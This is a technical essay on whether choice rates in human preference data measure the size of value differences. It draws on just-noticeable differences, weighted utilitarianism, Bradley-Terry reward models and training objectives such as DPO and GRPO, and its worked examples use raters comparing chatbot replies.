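1. The planner's utility rises whenever one person's utility rises, even by an unnoticeable amount. If x is very slightly better than y for person i, there is a third bundle w that x beats by more than the threshold and y doesn't. Consistency makes the planner prefer x to w but not y to w, so x must have the higher social utility.
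2. The planner's utility therefore depends only on the individual utilities, and it depends on them continuously.
3. Now raise person i's utility by exactly δi. Person i has no preference for the change, so neither does the planner, and u0 rises by at most δ0. Raise it by a hair more and person i does prefer the change, so the planner does too, and u0 rises by more than δ0. By continuity, a rise of exactly δi adds exactly δ0.

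Repeating the third step for one person after another gives the sum. The sum is exact only on a grid of allocations that differ by whole numbers of JNDs for every person. Between the grid points, the planner's utility is increasing and continuous but can otherwise take any shape. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest filling the gaps by using every detection rate from 50% to 100% instead of 75% alone. This requires Consistency at each rate and some further axioms linking the rates. Preference training would need this extension because many pairs of replies are less than one JND apart.

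The first part of the axiom is hard to dispute. If one person prefers a change and it affects nobody else, the planner should approve it. The second part forbids the planner to care about a difference that the person can't detect, and the result depends on this part. Without it, as Argenziano and Gilboa point out, the planner could give some people extra weight or combine utilities in a way that isn't a sum. They read it as a rule against worrying over trifles, but it seems harder to defend if the undetected difference is a trace of lead in someone's drinking water.

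### Inverse weights, proportional weights and equal weights

The abstract of the 2016 draft describes the weights as the inverse of the JNDs. The abstract of *Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2017) instead describes them as proportional to the JNDs, and the abstract of the published article (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2019) keeps that wording.

The formula has δi in the denominator, so the weight on ui is inversely proportional to the JND. When ui and δi are in the same units, such as points on a rating scale, someone with half another person's JND gets twice the weight per unit of utility. If each person's utility is instead measured in their own JNDs, the weights are equal. The published wording fits the formula only if it means that a gain counts in proportion to the number of JNDs it contains.

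This also explains why Ng calls his result unweighted utilitarianism while Argenziano and Gilboa call theirs weighted. In a later reply, Ng points out that he had set everyone's JND to one from the start, whereas they let the thresholds differ and corrected for this with weights. The two sums are the same. Argenziano and Gilboa agreed that the reply clarified the relationship.

Ng still disagrees with Argenziano and Gilboa about the axioms. They object that his criterion would let a planner take one cent from a person who won't miss it and give it to another who will notice the gain, which they say feels like deception. Their own axiom never applies to such a transfer, because it covers only changes to one person's bundle. Ng replies that the transfer is still an improvement by their sum once all side effects are counted. He is right that the sum goes up, but their planner also has a threshold.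 If one person gains 1.2 JNDs and the other loses 0.6, the net gain of 0.6 is too small for the planner to have a preference.

Ng's more important point is that Consistency is compelling only if people care about nothing except their own bundles of goods, and if nothing they share, such as a public park, changes. Otherwise, changing one person's bundle may affect everybody. He proposes holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their bundles, which gives the same theorem for shared goods. But choice data alone are then no longer enough, and Argenziano and Gilboa had presented their sufficiency as the main attraction.

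Raters who compare the same two replies are in the shared case. If Ana and Ben are both judging what a single model should say, a developer can't switch Ana from the blunt reply to the warm one while leaving Ben with the blunt one. A model that adapted its replies to each user would come closer to private bundles. For ordinary preference training, though, the theorem applies only in Ng's amended form, which requires knowing when the other raters' utilities stay the same.

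### Three raters on a seven-point scale

Suppose three raters score replies from 1 to 7. The first scores A one point above B and has a sensitivity of 2 per point. The other two each score B one point above A and have a sensitivity of 0.5 per point.

| Rater | Prefers | Gap in points | Sensitivity (b) | Rate of picking the preferred reply | One JND in points | Gap in JNDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
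| First | A | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Second | B | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| Third | B | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 2.2 | 0.46 |

In log-odds, A gets 2 and B gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so A wins by two to one. A also wins by two to one in JNDs, with 1.8 against 0.9. If we count points or people instead, B wins by two to one.

Edgeworth's rule gives A. It weights each rater's points in inverse proportion to that rater's just-noticeable difference (JND). The JND is 1.10 / b, so the weight per point is proportional to b, and the first rater's point counts four times as much as anyone else's. Adding up log-odds across raters is therefore equivalent to giving every JND equal weight, whether or not the developer intends it.

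Ordinary reward modelling pools the choices first, which gives a slightly different result. The three raters pick A 88%, 38% and 38% of the time, which averages to 55%, so A still wins, but by a fitted gap of only 0.18. Pooling limits the influence of one very consistent rater, since nobody can pick A more than 100% of the time. If two more raters like the second and third join, the log-odds tie, with a total of 2 on each side, but B gets 52% of the pooled choices.

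Which reply is better depends on why the second and third raters are less sensitive. If a point is worth the same to all three raters, and the second and third are just tired, B is better, and the JND count gives the first rater extra weight only for being more alert. If the second and third use "one point" for differences that hardly matter to them, A may well be better. The choice rates are the same in both cases. A developer could also rescale the raters in other ways, such as by giving all their scores the same spread, but these methods need their own assumptions.

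### People who notice more count for more

Edgeworth accepted that his unit favours people who feel more finely. He compared distributing wealth to dividing fuel among engines of different efficiency to get the most energy. Each extra bit of wealth should go where it adds the most pleasure, so people with a greater capacity for pleasure end up with more. He expected the shares to become equal only in a famine, because no refined enjoyment can make up for starvation.

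Argenziano and Gilboa defend the same weighting with cases where it seems fair, and where the people who notice a difference are also the people it harms. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the car park and every step, while a healthy driver may not, so a reserved space produces more JNDs for the disabled driver. A poor person notices a loss of $100 that a rich person might not notice, so the weighting supports progressive taxation.

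They also give a case where the weighting seems unfair. Two people are to share a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur tastes many JNDs between them and the layperson tastes none, so the rule gives the connoisseur the fine bottle. What makes this objectionable, they suggest, is that the layperson could learn, and that the connoisseur may have learned only by being rich enough to drink good wine. Their answer is to count JNDs over time. In their model, a person who drinks an amount w of fine wine in the first period has a sensitivity in the second of

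A + B × (1 − exp(−w))

where A is the sensitivity the person starts with and B is the most that practice can add. Enjoyment in each period is the sensitivity times ln(1 + amount drunk).

How far this helps the layperson depends on the numbers. Suppose there is one fine bottle per period. The connoisseur has a fixed sensitivity of 1, and the layperson starts at 0.2 and can gain up to 2. Giving the first bottle to the layperson produces 0.14 units of enjoyment instead of the 0.69 the connoisseur would get, a loss of 0.55. It also raises the layperson's sensitivity to 1.46, so the best division of each later bottle yields 1.04 instead of 0.69. If the effect lasts, it takes two later bottles to make up the loss. Argenziano and Gilboa say that their case gets stronger with more periods.

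The reply fails for people who can't learn, whose share stays permanently smaller. Edgeworth drew the opposite conclusion, that the most advanced people should get more education because they were probably the most capable of improvement. Counting JNDs is compatible with either policy, because the choice depends on who learns faster.

A rater's sensitivity can change for reasons unrelated to need or taste. Someone reading in a second language may rate every reply less consistently and would then get less weight on all of them. Argenziano and Gilboa's 2016 draft mentions that a coffee drinker who can't taste small differences in sugar could use a kitchen scale, which would reveal finer preferences. Under their formula, the drinker who buys the scale also gains weight in the social sum. Similarly, a rater who looks up facts would gain weight over a colleague who doesn't. A developer might want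 this for questions of accuracy, but the extra weight would reward good evidence rather than measure how much the answer matters to the rater.

### Whether there is anything to measure

A more radical objection is that there is no fact about whether Ana's preference is stronger than Ben's. Narens and Skyrms (2017), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, discuss a sceptical idea that Narens had earlier proposed with Luce. For example, Adam washes the dishes because he believes Eve minds it more. This belief may be a convention that the couple reached by adjusting to each other over the years, though they may think they discovered a fact.

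Narens and Skyrms give each partner a number for converting Eve's utilities into Adam's. Whenever the numbers differ, the partners move them closer together, and Narens and Skyrms prove that under quite general conditions the partners end up agreeing. But the number they agree on depends on how much each partner concedes. Suppose Adam starts at 1 and Eve at 3, and in every round Adam closes an eighth of the gap and Eve a quarter. They settle at about 1.67. If they swap rates, they settle at about 2.33. Raters who discuss examples until their scores match might likewise agree on what a point is worth without having learned anything about one another's feelings.

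The sceptical idea could be tested by checking whether conversions between three people are consistent. If Eve's utilities are multiplied by 2 to get Adam's, and Adam's by 2 to get a third person's, then Eve's should be multiplied by 4 to get the third person's. Pairs who settled their conversions separately might arrive at 3, which would show that at least one of the three agreements isn't an objective fact. Narens and Skyrms had no such data. JNDs would pass the test automatically, because the ratios of three people's thresholds are always consistent in this way. That is a practical advantage over negotiated conversions, but it doesn't prove much, since weighting people by their height would also pass.

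In 1871, the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that nobody could ever discover this if the ratio were the same for every feeling. The JND doesn't solve this problem, because choices alone can't separate a rater's values from b. If Ben cared a thousand times more and his b were a thousand times smaller, he would have the same number of JNDs between any two replies. Giving his JND the same weight as Ana's means assuming that one JND is the same amount of value for both of them.

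Argenziano and Gilboa hold that choice data give a definite meaning to the statement that one person's preference spans more just-noticeable differences (JNDs) than another's, but they acknowledge that a planner could still put more weight on the second person. They don't compare levels of happiness, so they don't have to say whether Ana is better off than Ben. The JNDs count equally because of Consistency, which is a moral axiom. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, takes a similar view of the methods economists use to weight gains to rich and poor. He finds that there is no objective way to compare wellbeing between people, and that every method in use depends on strong assumptions its users don't always recognise. A developer who adds up log-odds from different raters also makes one of these assumptions, and more choice data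 from the same raters would not show whether it is true.

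## The case that a detectable difference is not a difference in value

Counting JNDs, for one rater or for many, assumes that the more consistently people prefer one reply to another, the more the replies differ in value. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give two cases that cast doubt on this. In one, two replies are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the other, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would pick the better reply nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same reward gap, even though the medical correction matters far more.

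These are thought experiments, and a defender of the JND might answer that the two rates would differ slightly. Perhaps raters would pick the correct spelling 99% of the time and the safe advice 99.9% of the time. But the gaps in log-odds would then be 4.6 and 6.9, so correcting the medical advice would be worth only one and a half times as much as correcting the spelling.

In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model fixes a medical error, worth 100, and a rival makes two minor improvements, worth 0.2 each. Choice rates can hardly express a ratio of 500 to 1. If raters pick the medical fix 99% of the time, they should pick a minor improvement only 50.2% of the time, but raters who notice the improvement will pick it more often than that. If they pick the minor improvement 99% of the time, the odds on the medical fix should be 99 to the power of 500, a number with nearly a thousand digits.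 A different link function wouldn't help much, because every link function gives equal gaps to pairs with equal choice rates.

The error matters because training trades some prompts off against others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The total loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

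They also prove that a record of winners alone can't settle such trade-offs. Suppose two developers agree on which reply is better for every prompt, but one cares more about medical prompts and the other about emails. Their records of winners are identical, so any training method must give them the same model. If the choice is between a model that is better at medicine and one that is better at emails, one developer gets the wrong model. Bradley-Terry training uses choice rates to decide how much each prompt matters, and the spelling case suggests that this gives the wrong weights.

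### Similar options are easier to compare

The spelling error is easy to notice partly because the two replies are otherwise the same. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo made the general point in 1969: for a given difference in value, people find similar options easier to compare. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, build this into a model in which the ease of comparing A with B rises with

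|v(A) − v(B)| / d(A,B)

where v is value and d measures how much the options differ in their features. A value difference of 0.1 between near-twins at a distance of 0.05 is as easy to judge as a difference of 10 between replies at a distance of 5. Bradley-Terry in effect treats d as the same for every pair.

Comparison is easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect, because there is nothing to trade off. Shubatt and Yang's example of phone plans comes close to this. The basic plan costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. A plan at $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte is obviously better for nearly everyone, since an extra 5 cents a month takes a dollar off every gigabyte. A plan at $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte is harder to compare with the basic plan, even though it saves a customer who uses 12 gigabytes a month $13.15, compared with $11.95 for the $11 plan.

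A small improvement that everyone notices can also produce choices that no single scale fits. Suppose a rater choosing between a warm reply and a blunt one picks each half the time. Somebody then corrects a typo in the warm reply, and the rater picks the corrected version over the original 98% of the time. If the choices came from a single scale, the original and the blunt reply would have the same value, so the corrected version would also beat the blunt reply 98% of the time. But a typo will hardly sway a rater who can't decide between warmth and bluntness. If the corrected version beats the blunt reply only 53% of the time, no link function can fit all three pairs.

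Thurstone's full equation can fit these choice rates because it includes the correlation between a rater's impressions of two replies. Two versions of the same reply make nearly the same impression on any given reading. If their dispersions are equal and the correlation is 0.999, a gap of 0.09 dispersions is enough for a 98% choice rate. The same gap gives a 53% rate between the corrected warm reply and the blunt one if the impressions are independent. Case V and Bradley-Terry leave out the correlation, so they score the typo correction as a large improvement.

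Shubatt and Yang also have evidence from experiments on choices among goods with several features (such as phone plans), lotteries and delayed payments. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict their earlier choice if the problem had the hardest trade-offs than if it had the easiest. Near-indifference and differences in taste did not fully explain this gap. The experiments did not include chatbot replies, but long replies that differ in tone, detail and accuracy seem at least as hard to compare as phone plans.

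Pooled data are much weaker evidence for the similarity argument. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, takes an example from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. On a single scale the last rate would have to be at least 84%. One might conclude that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but a mixture of people with firm tastes gives the same figures:

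| Share of people | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

The typo pattern could also come from a crowd in which half the people always want warmth, half always want bluntness, and nobody ever wavers. Si tested the snack data and a set of image-similarity judgments, and found that differences between people explained the failures in both better than difficulty of comparison did. But mixed tastes can't explain every pattern. Si shows that no mixture of people who each follow a single scale can produce a 90% preference for A over B, 90% for B over C, and only 60% for A over C.

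Si's result weakens one piece of the critics' evidence but doesn't help the defenders much. If everyone has firm tastes, the 84% for KitKat is just the share of people who prefer it, and it contains no information about how strongly any of them do.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

The opposite error is to read a weak preference as a small difference. A choice between health insurance plans, one of Si's examples, can be close to random because the plans are hard to compare, even when one is much better. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) applies this point to preference training. Raters may split evenly over two replies because the replies are about equally good, or because one has a serious fault that takes time or expertise to find.

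Xing's model is

log-odds of choosing A = default + b × (v(A) − v(B))

Here v is the value the rater would put on a reply after considering everything relevant. The default is a tendency unrelated to value, such as picking the reply on the left or the one in a familiar format. The sensitivity, b, now depends on the pair as well as the rater.

The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of finding out. In the standard version, b is one divided by the cost of information (the theory's term for this effort), so a rater gives half as much weight to a fact that is twice as hard to check. Xing treats the equation as a simplification motivated by the theory, because it follows exactly from the theory only in special cases.

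The table applies the model, without defaults, to four hypothetical pairs.

| What makes one reply better | Difference in value | b | Log-odds | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly clearer wording | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A correct dose that raters would have to look up | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 55% |
| No obvious spelling error | 0.2 | 23 | 4.6 | 99% |
| No obviously dangerous advice | 10 | 0.46 | 4.6 | 99% |

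Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds column is the measure of value, so the correct dose counts the same as clearer wording, and the correct spelling counts 23 times as much as the correct dose.

Collecting more labels doesn't fix this. A thousand comparisons of the replies about the dose would measure the log-odds of 0.2 quite precisely, but they still couldn't separate b from the difference in value.

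Low sensitivity also increases the number of labels needed to learn even which reply is better. Xing shows that the information in each label about the difference in value shrinks with the square of b, so halving b roughly quadruples that number. Suppose a developer knows that the log-odds are 0.2 in favour of one reply or the other, and wants to pick the wrong reply at most 5% of the time. By Xing's bound, this takes more than 80 labels. If the log-odds are 0.1, it takes more than 320.

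An even split may therefore be a poor reason for a developer to send a pair out for more labels. If raters split evenly because none of them looked up the dose, another hundred labels would be just as random. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, pairs near 50% still look like the best use of money, because a label is most informative when the rewards are close. Xing advises being especially suspicious of even splits on pairs where safety is at stake.

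### How three correct majorities give a wrong ranking

Xing uses three items to show that unequal sensitivity can also reverse the order of the fitted rewards. A has a value of 2, B has 1 and C has 0, and there are no defaults. Suppose, for example, that B and C are two drafts of the same reply, and C has a glaring mistake. A is a better reply organised quite differently, so it is hard to compare with either draft.

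| Pair | Difference in value | b | Log-odds | Rate of picking the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. Suppose raters compare each pair 100 times and choose at exactly these rates. A wins 60 comparisons against B and 60 against C, 120 in total. B wins 40 against A and 88 against C, 128 in total. C wins 52 in total.

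When every pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks items by their total wins, because its best fit has to reproduce each item's total. It therefore puts B first, with fitted rewards of 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. These rewards imply that raters pick B over A 53% of the time, but raters actually pick A 60% of the time. B leads because its advantage over C is so easy to see, and further training would push the language model towards B.

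The result also depends on how often the developer shows each pair. If raters had seen B and C together only 25 times, with the same choice rates, the fitted rewards would be 0.67 for A and 0.53 for B, restoring the correct order.

In this example, the problem can be detected from the choice rates alone. The log-odds from A to B and from B to C add up to 2.4, but the direct comparison of A with C gives only 0.4. Xing proves that a Bradley-Terry scale can reproduce the choice rates exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. This condition extends the single-rater additivity test to any number of items. Xing finds a small but statistically significant violation of it in public votes on chatbots, though pooling different voters and prompts could also have caused this.

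### Data that pass the test

Unfortunately, a scale can pass the additivity test and still fail to measure value. Suppose b is the same for every pair and raters have a constant leaning towards confident replies, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds whenever a confident reply meets a hesitant one. If b is 1, and a hesitant reply is better than a confident one by 1, the log-odds are 0.5 in favour of the worse reply, and it wins 62% of the time. Every loop still adds up to zero, because the fitted reward simply absorbs the leaning:

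fitted reward = b × value + bonus for confidence

Xing gives familiar formats and concise answers as examples of things that could earn such a bonus.

Even without default leanings, data that fit Bradley-Terry perfectly don't determine the sizes of the differences in value if the sensitivity b can vary from pair to pair. Take three replies with fitted rewards of 0, 1.1 and 2.2. Their real values might be 0, 1 and 2, with a b of 1.1 for every pair. They might also be 0, 1 and 100, with a b of 1.1 for the lower pair, about 0.011 for the upper pair and 0.022 for the outer pair. Both sets of values predict the same choices. Xing proves more generally that, without default leanings, any values that agree with the direction of every majority can explain the data, given suitable sensitivities. If the default leanings can vary freely too, any values at all can explain the data, even values in the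 reverse order. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity.

However, the proof allows b to be chosen freely for each pair, and the log-odds in the example add up only if the three sensitivities match the values exactly. A scale with a single b explains the same data without that coincidence. Scientists usually prefer such an explanation, and it would be a reasonable starting point if many pairs passed the test.

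Simplicity may not be a reliable guide to human motives, however. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that a preference for simple models can't rule out even the theory that people act to frustrate their own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a rushed choice is weaker evidence about someone's preferences than one made after long thought. The assumption restricts the possible values of b, but someone still has to find out how much attention each pair got.

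### Unanimous choices and pairs judged once

So far the choice rates have at least fixed the log-odds. When the choices are unanimous, even the log-odds have no finite estimate, because the loss keeps pushing the gap wider. (Xing's proof that the Bradley-Terry fit settles on finite rewards accordingly requires every choice rate to be strictly between 0 and 100%.)

In practice something else stops the gap from growing. Developers can use regularisation, which means adding a cost for extreme numbers or limiting the training in some other way. For a simple case, suppose the developer adds a cost of

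(k / 2) × gap²

to the loss for a single choice. The gap stops growing where the push from the label equals the pull from the cost:

1 / (1 + exp(gap)) = k × gap

| k | Fitted gap after one choice | In JNDs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The rater clicked once in every row, so the gaps differ only because the developer chose different values of k. With k at 0.01, a hundred unanimous choices give a gap of 7.2, while a single choice gives 3.4, so the gap also depends on how many labels the developer bought. Whatever the value of k, the correct spelling and the safe medical advice get the same gap, as long as raters are unanimous about both and judge them equally often.

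This is the normal situation in preference training. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two replies to a prompt. A single choice is always unanimous, so the data can't show how often raters would choose one reply over the other.

The reward model gets around this by generalizing. Suppose the data include 1,000 different pairs in which one reply has a spelling error, and the reply without it wins 980 times. A reward model that learns to recognise spelling errors, with nothing else to distinguish the pairs, will give the error-free reply odds of 49 to 1, which is a reward gap of 3.9. Those odds come from a real frequency, and if all the pairs are alike in value and sensitivity, that frequency is a good substitute for asking one rater the same question 1,000 times.

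But which pairs count as alike depends on what the reward model has learned to recognise. Suppose it can't identify a wrong dose, and in its medical examples the longer reply won 70% of the time. It will then score the longer reply 0.85 higher, whichever reply has the correct dose. A developer can read that number as strength of preference only if the raters notice the error and the reward model learns to tell it apart from length.

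### If sensitivity is the same for every pair

The defenders' best reply uses the same equation. If there are no defaults and b is the same for every pair, the fitted reward is the true value multiplied by b, so b changes only the unit and the ratios between gaps are correct. On this view, the critics have found a fault in how developers collect judgments, which developers could correct by giving raters more time, better information or expert help.

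The earlier rater cared equally about email tone and drug dosages, but the fitted gap for tone was twice as large. If a drug reference doubled the rater's sensitivity to dosages, the rater would pick the correct dosage 90% of the time instead of 75%, matching the rate for tone, and the two gaps would be equal. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to help people judge work they can't easily evaluate alone, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In Xing's model, such help is useful to the extent that it raises b on the comparisons that matter.

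The repair works only if it makes the rater equally sensitive to dosage and tone. If the drug reference lets the rater pick the correct dosage 99% of the time, the gap for dosage becomes about twice the gap for tone, even though the rater still cares equally about both. A developer who knows only the choice rates can't tell when to stop improving the reference. The developer would also need pairs whose differences in value are known from another source, which is why Whitfill and Slocum ask raters how much they would pay for an improvement.

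Better evaluation doesn't solve the spelling case either. Raters already notice both the misspelling and the dangerous advice, but they notice the misspelling too easily for how little it matters. To make the difference inferred from their choices as small as it should be, a developer would have to make raters worse at spotting spelling errors. If better evaluation made raters perfect, they would agree on every pair with a real difference, and their choices would show which response was better but not by how much. Choice rates can measure the size of a difference only while raters still make mistakes or change their minds, and the measurement is correct only if this variation is equally large for every pair.

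A defender could answer that raters would still waver somewhat with perfect information, because people's priorities shift from day to day, and that this remaining variation reflects value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues link preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed, and Xing defines value similarly. Such a standard determines which reply a person would choose on reflection, but not how much better that reply is, unless one also assumes that reflective people waver equally between any two replies that differ equally in value. The typo example counts against that assumption too, since a rater whose priorities shift every day between warmth and bluntness would still prefer the corrected reply every time.

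## The case that training needs only the order

One view is that the sizes of reward differences mostly don't matter, contrary to what both defenders and critics of the just-noticeable difference (JND) assume. On this view, the reward is a tool for steering the model, and its scale is a technical setting, like the learning rate. Developers can stretch or compress the numbers, provided that better replies still get higher ones.

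### Picking the best of several replies

The order of the scores is clearly enough for one common use of a reward model, best-of-n selection. The language model writes n replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four replies score 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 3, the user gets the fourth, and would still get it if the developer cubed the scores or replaced them with 1, 2, 3 and 4.

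The order even determines how selective the method is. The chance that at least one of n replies falls in the top tenth of what the model would write is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 34% for four replies and 81% for sixteen, whatever the scores are. The order doesn't show whether the extra twelve replies are worth their cost, though. A developer who can afford twenty replies in total, for a prompt about a drug dose and a prompt about an email, needs to know on which prompt a better reply matters more.

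### Order consistency

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, make order the general goal of reward modelling. They call a reward model order-consistent if, for any two replies A and B,

(fitted(A) − fitted(B)) × (true(A) − true(B)) > 0

so that the fitted rewards always differ in the same direction as the true ones. The fitted reward is then some increasing function of the true reward. It may predict choice rates badly, but Sun and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because developers want a reliable ranking of outputs and not a forecast of what raters will click. They say that order is enough for methods based on sampling, such as best-of-n, and for contextual bandits, which are problems where a system sees a situation and picks one option.

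They assume less about raters than Bradley-Terry does: raters are more likely to be right when the true gap is larger, and their accuracy can follow any increasing curve between 50% and 100%. From this they prove that a model whose ordering agrees with nearly all the labels also orders most pairs correctly. But the guarantee needs very clean labels. Suppose the model's ordering matches 99.9% of the labels, and raters are right at least 99% of the time on 95% of pairs. The theorem then guarantees that the model orders at least 82% of pairs correctly. For a pair that raters get right only 75% of the time, the corresponding bound is about 55%, barely better than chance.

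They propose an ordinary classifier instead of Bradley-Terry. It takes one reply at a time and predicts whether that reply won its comparison. The classifier's score serves as the reward. They tested it in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models, two datasets and six levels of label noise, and concluded that it is an effective alternative.

A method that aims for the correct order can still get it wrong. In Xing's example of three replies, Bradley-Terry ranked B above the better reply A, although the majority was right about every pair. A method that chose the ranking consistent with the most labels would get this right, because the true order A, B, C agrees with 208 of the 300 labels and the order B, A, C with only 188. The classifier would make the same mistake as Bradley-Terry, because A won 60% of its comparisons and B won 64%.

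### Training on the probability of being preferred

Some methods have no reward scale. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), theorists began to drop the link function because it forces preferences to be transitive, whereas human feedback may contain cycles. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model that estimates the probability that a rater prefers one reply to a prompt over another.

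*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines the preference for one language model over another as the average probability that the first model's reply is preferred to the second's. The goal of training is then a Nash equilibrium, which here means a model that no rival beats more than half the time.

If one reply to a prompt beats every other reply, the equilibrium is to give that reply every time, whether it wins 51% or 99% of its comparisons. Only the order matters in this case. Suppose instead that the preferences form a cycle, and raters pick A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. The equilibrium is then to give C two thirds of the time, and A and B one sixth of the time each. If the 90% were 60%, each reply would be given one third of the time. The choice rates affect the result here, even though no reward model has converted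 them into a scale.

They also matter when the model has to trade off performance on one prompt against another, because the method averages the win probability across all prompts. A gain of 40 percentage points on one prompt outweighs a loss of 30 on another. This average can't show which improvement matters more in Whitfill and Slocum's comparison of spelling and medical advice, since raters notice both improvements almost every time.

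### The penalty weight and the exponential formula

Size comes back in a more obvious way when developers train the language model on a reward. The usual objective, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, is

average reward − λ × drift

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. Drift is the trained model's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. It is the average of ln(p / p₀) over the trained model's replies, where p₀ and p are a reply's probabilities before and after training.

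To find the best model, suppose training shifts a little probability from reply B to reply A. The average reward rises in proportion to r(A) − r(B). The penalty rises in proportion to

λ × [ln(p(A) / p₀(A)) − ln(p(B) / p₀(B))]

At the optimum the two are equal, and rearranging gives

p(A) / p(B) = p₀(A) / p₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / λ)

Each reply's probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / λ). Under Bradley-Terry, one JND is a reward difference of ln 3, so each JND multiplies the odds by 3^(1/λ). The table gives the odds of the better reply over the worse one when both were equally likely at the start.

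| Gap between the replies | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a JND | 1.7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 243 to 1 |
| One JND | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
| Two JNDs | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |

When λ is 1, the trained model gives the better reply exactly as often as raters pick it. Lowering λ to 0.1 makes the model give the better reply almost every time, even when a quarter of raters reject that reply.

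The formula partly supports the view that scale is a technical choice. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, and developers choose λ, so the unit has no meaning of its own. But λ can only correct a factor common to all the rewards. In the earlier example, a poor, a decent and an excellent reply have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. If they start out equally likely and λ is 1, the trained model gives the excellent reply 84% of the time. Lowering the excellent reply's reward to 1.5 keeps the order the same but reduces its share to 55%.

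Someone who thinks the order is enough can answer that a small λ makes the best reply win in either case, which is true if that reply is reasonably common to begin with. But if it starts out a million times less likely than its rival and λ is 0.1, a lead of one JND raises its share to only 6%, while a lead of two JNDs raises it to more than 99.9%.

The penalty also determines how far the model moves on each prompt. When λ is 1 and the two replies start out equally likely, a gap of one JND leads to a drift of 0.13 and a gap of two JNDs to a drift of 0.37. The model therefore changes more on prompts with larger fitted gaps, which are the wrong prompts if their gaps are large only because the difference is easy to see.

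Methods without a reward model don't avoid this. DPO uses the same formula in reverse, and treats

λ × [ln(p(A) / p₀(A)) − ln(p(B) / p₀(B))]

as the Bradley-Terry reward gap. Nash learning also has a version with a penalty for drift, but it puts preference probabilities in the exponent, and these can't exceed 1. With λ at 0.1 and two equally likely replies, a 75% preference gives odds of 12 to 1, and a 99% preference gives 134 to 1. Bradley-Terry would give 99 to the power of 10. So replacing log-odds with probabilities is itself a choice of scale, and one that makes strong preferences count for much less.

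### Dividing by the spread in GRPO

One popular training method removes part of the scale. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Lambert traces to DeepSeek's work on mathematics, has the model write a group of replies to each prompt. It then turns each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the reply:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

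Suppose two replies to one prompt have rewards of 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If two replies to another prompt have rewards of 0 and 10, the mean and standard deviation are both 5, so the advantages are again −1 and +1 and both prompts get the same update. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with two replies, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference.

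With three or more replies, the relative sizes of the rewards within the group still affect training. After normalization, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 become −1.07, −0.27 and +1.34, while rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 become −1.34, +0.27 and +1.07. The order is the same, but training discourages the middle reply in the first case and encourages it in the second.

Across prompts, however, the division removes most of the information about size. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that no advantage can exceed the square root of one less than the group size, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. If seven replies have a reward of 0, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 1,000.

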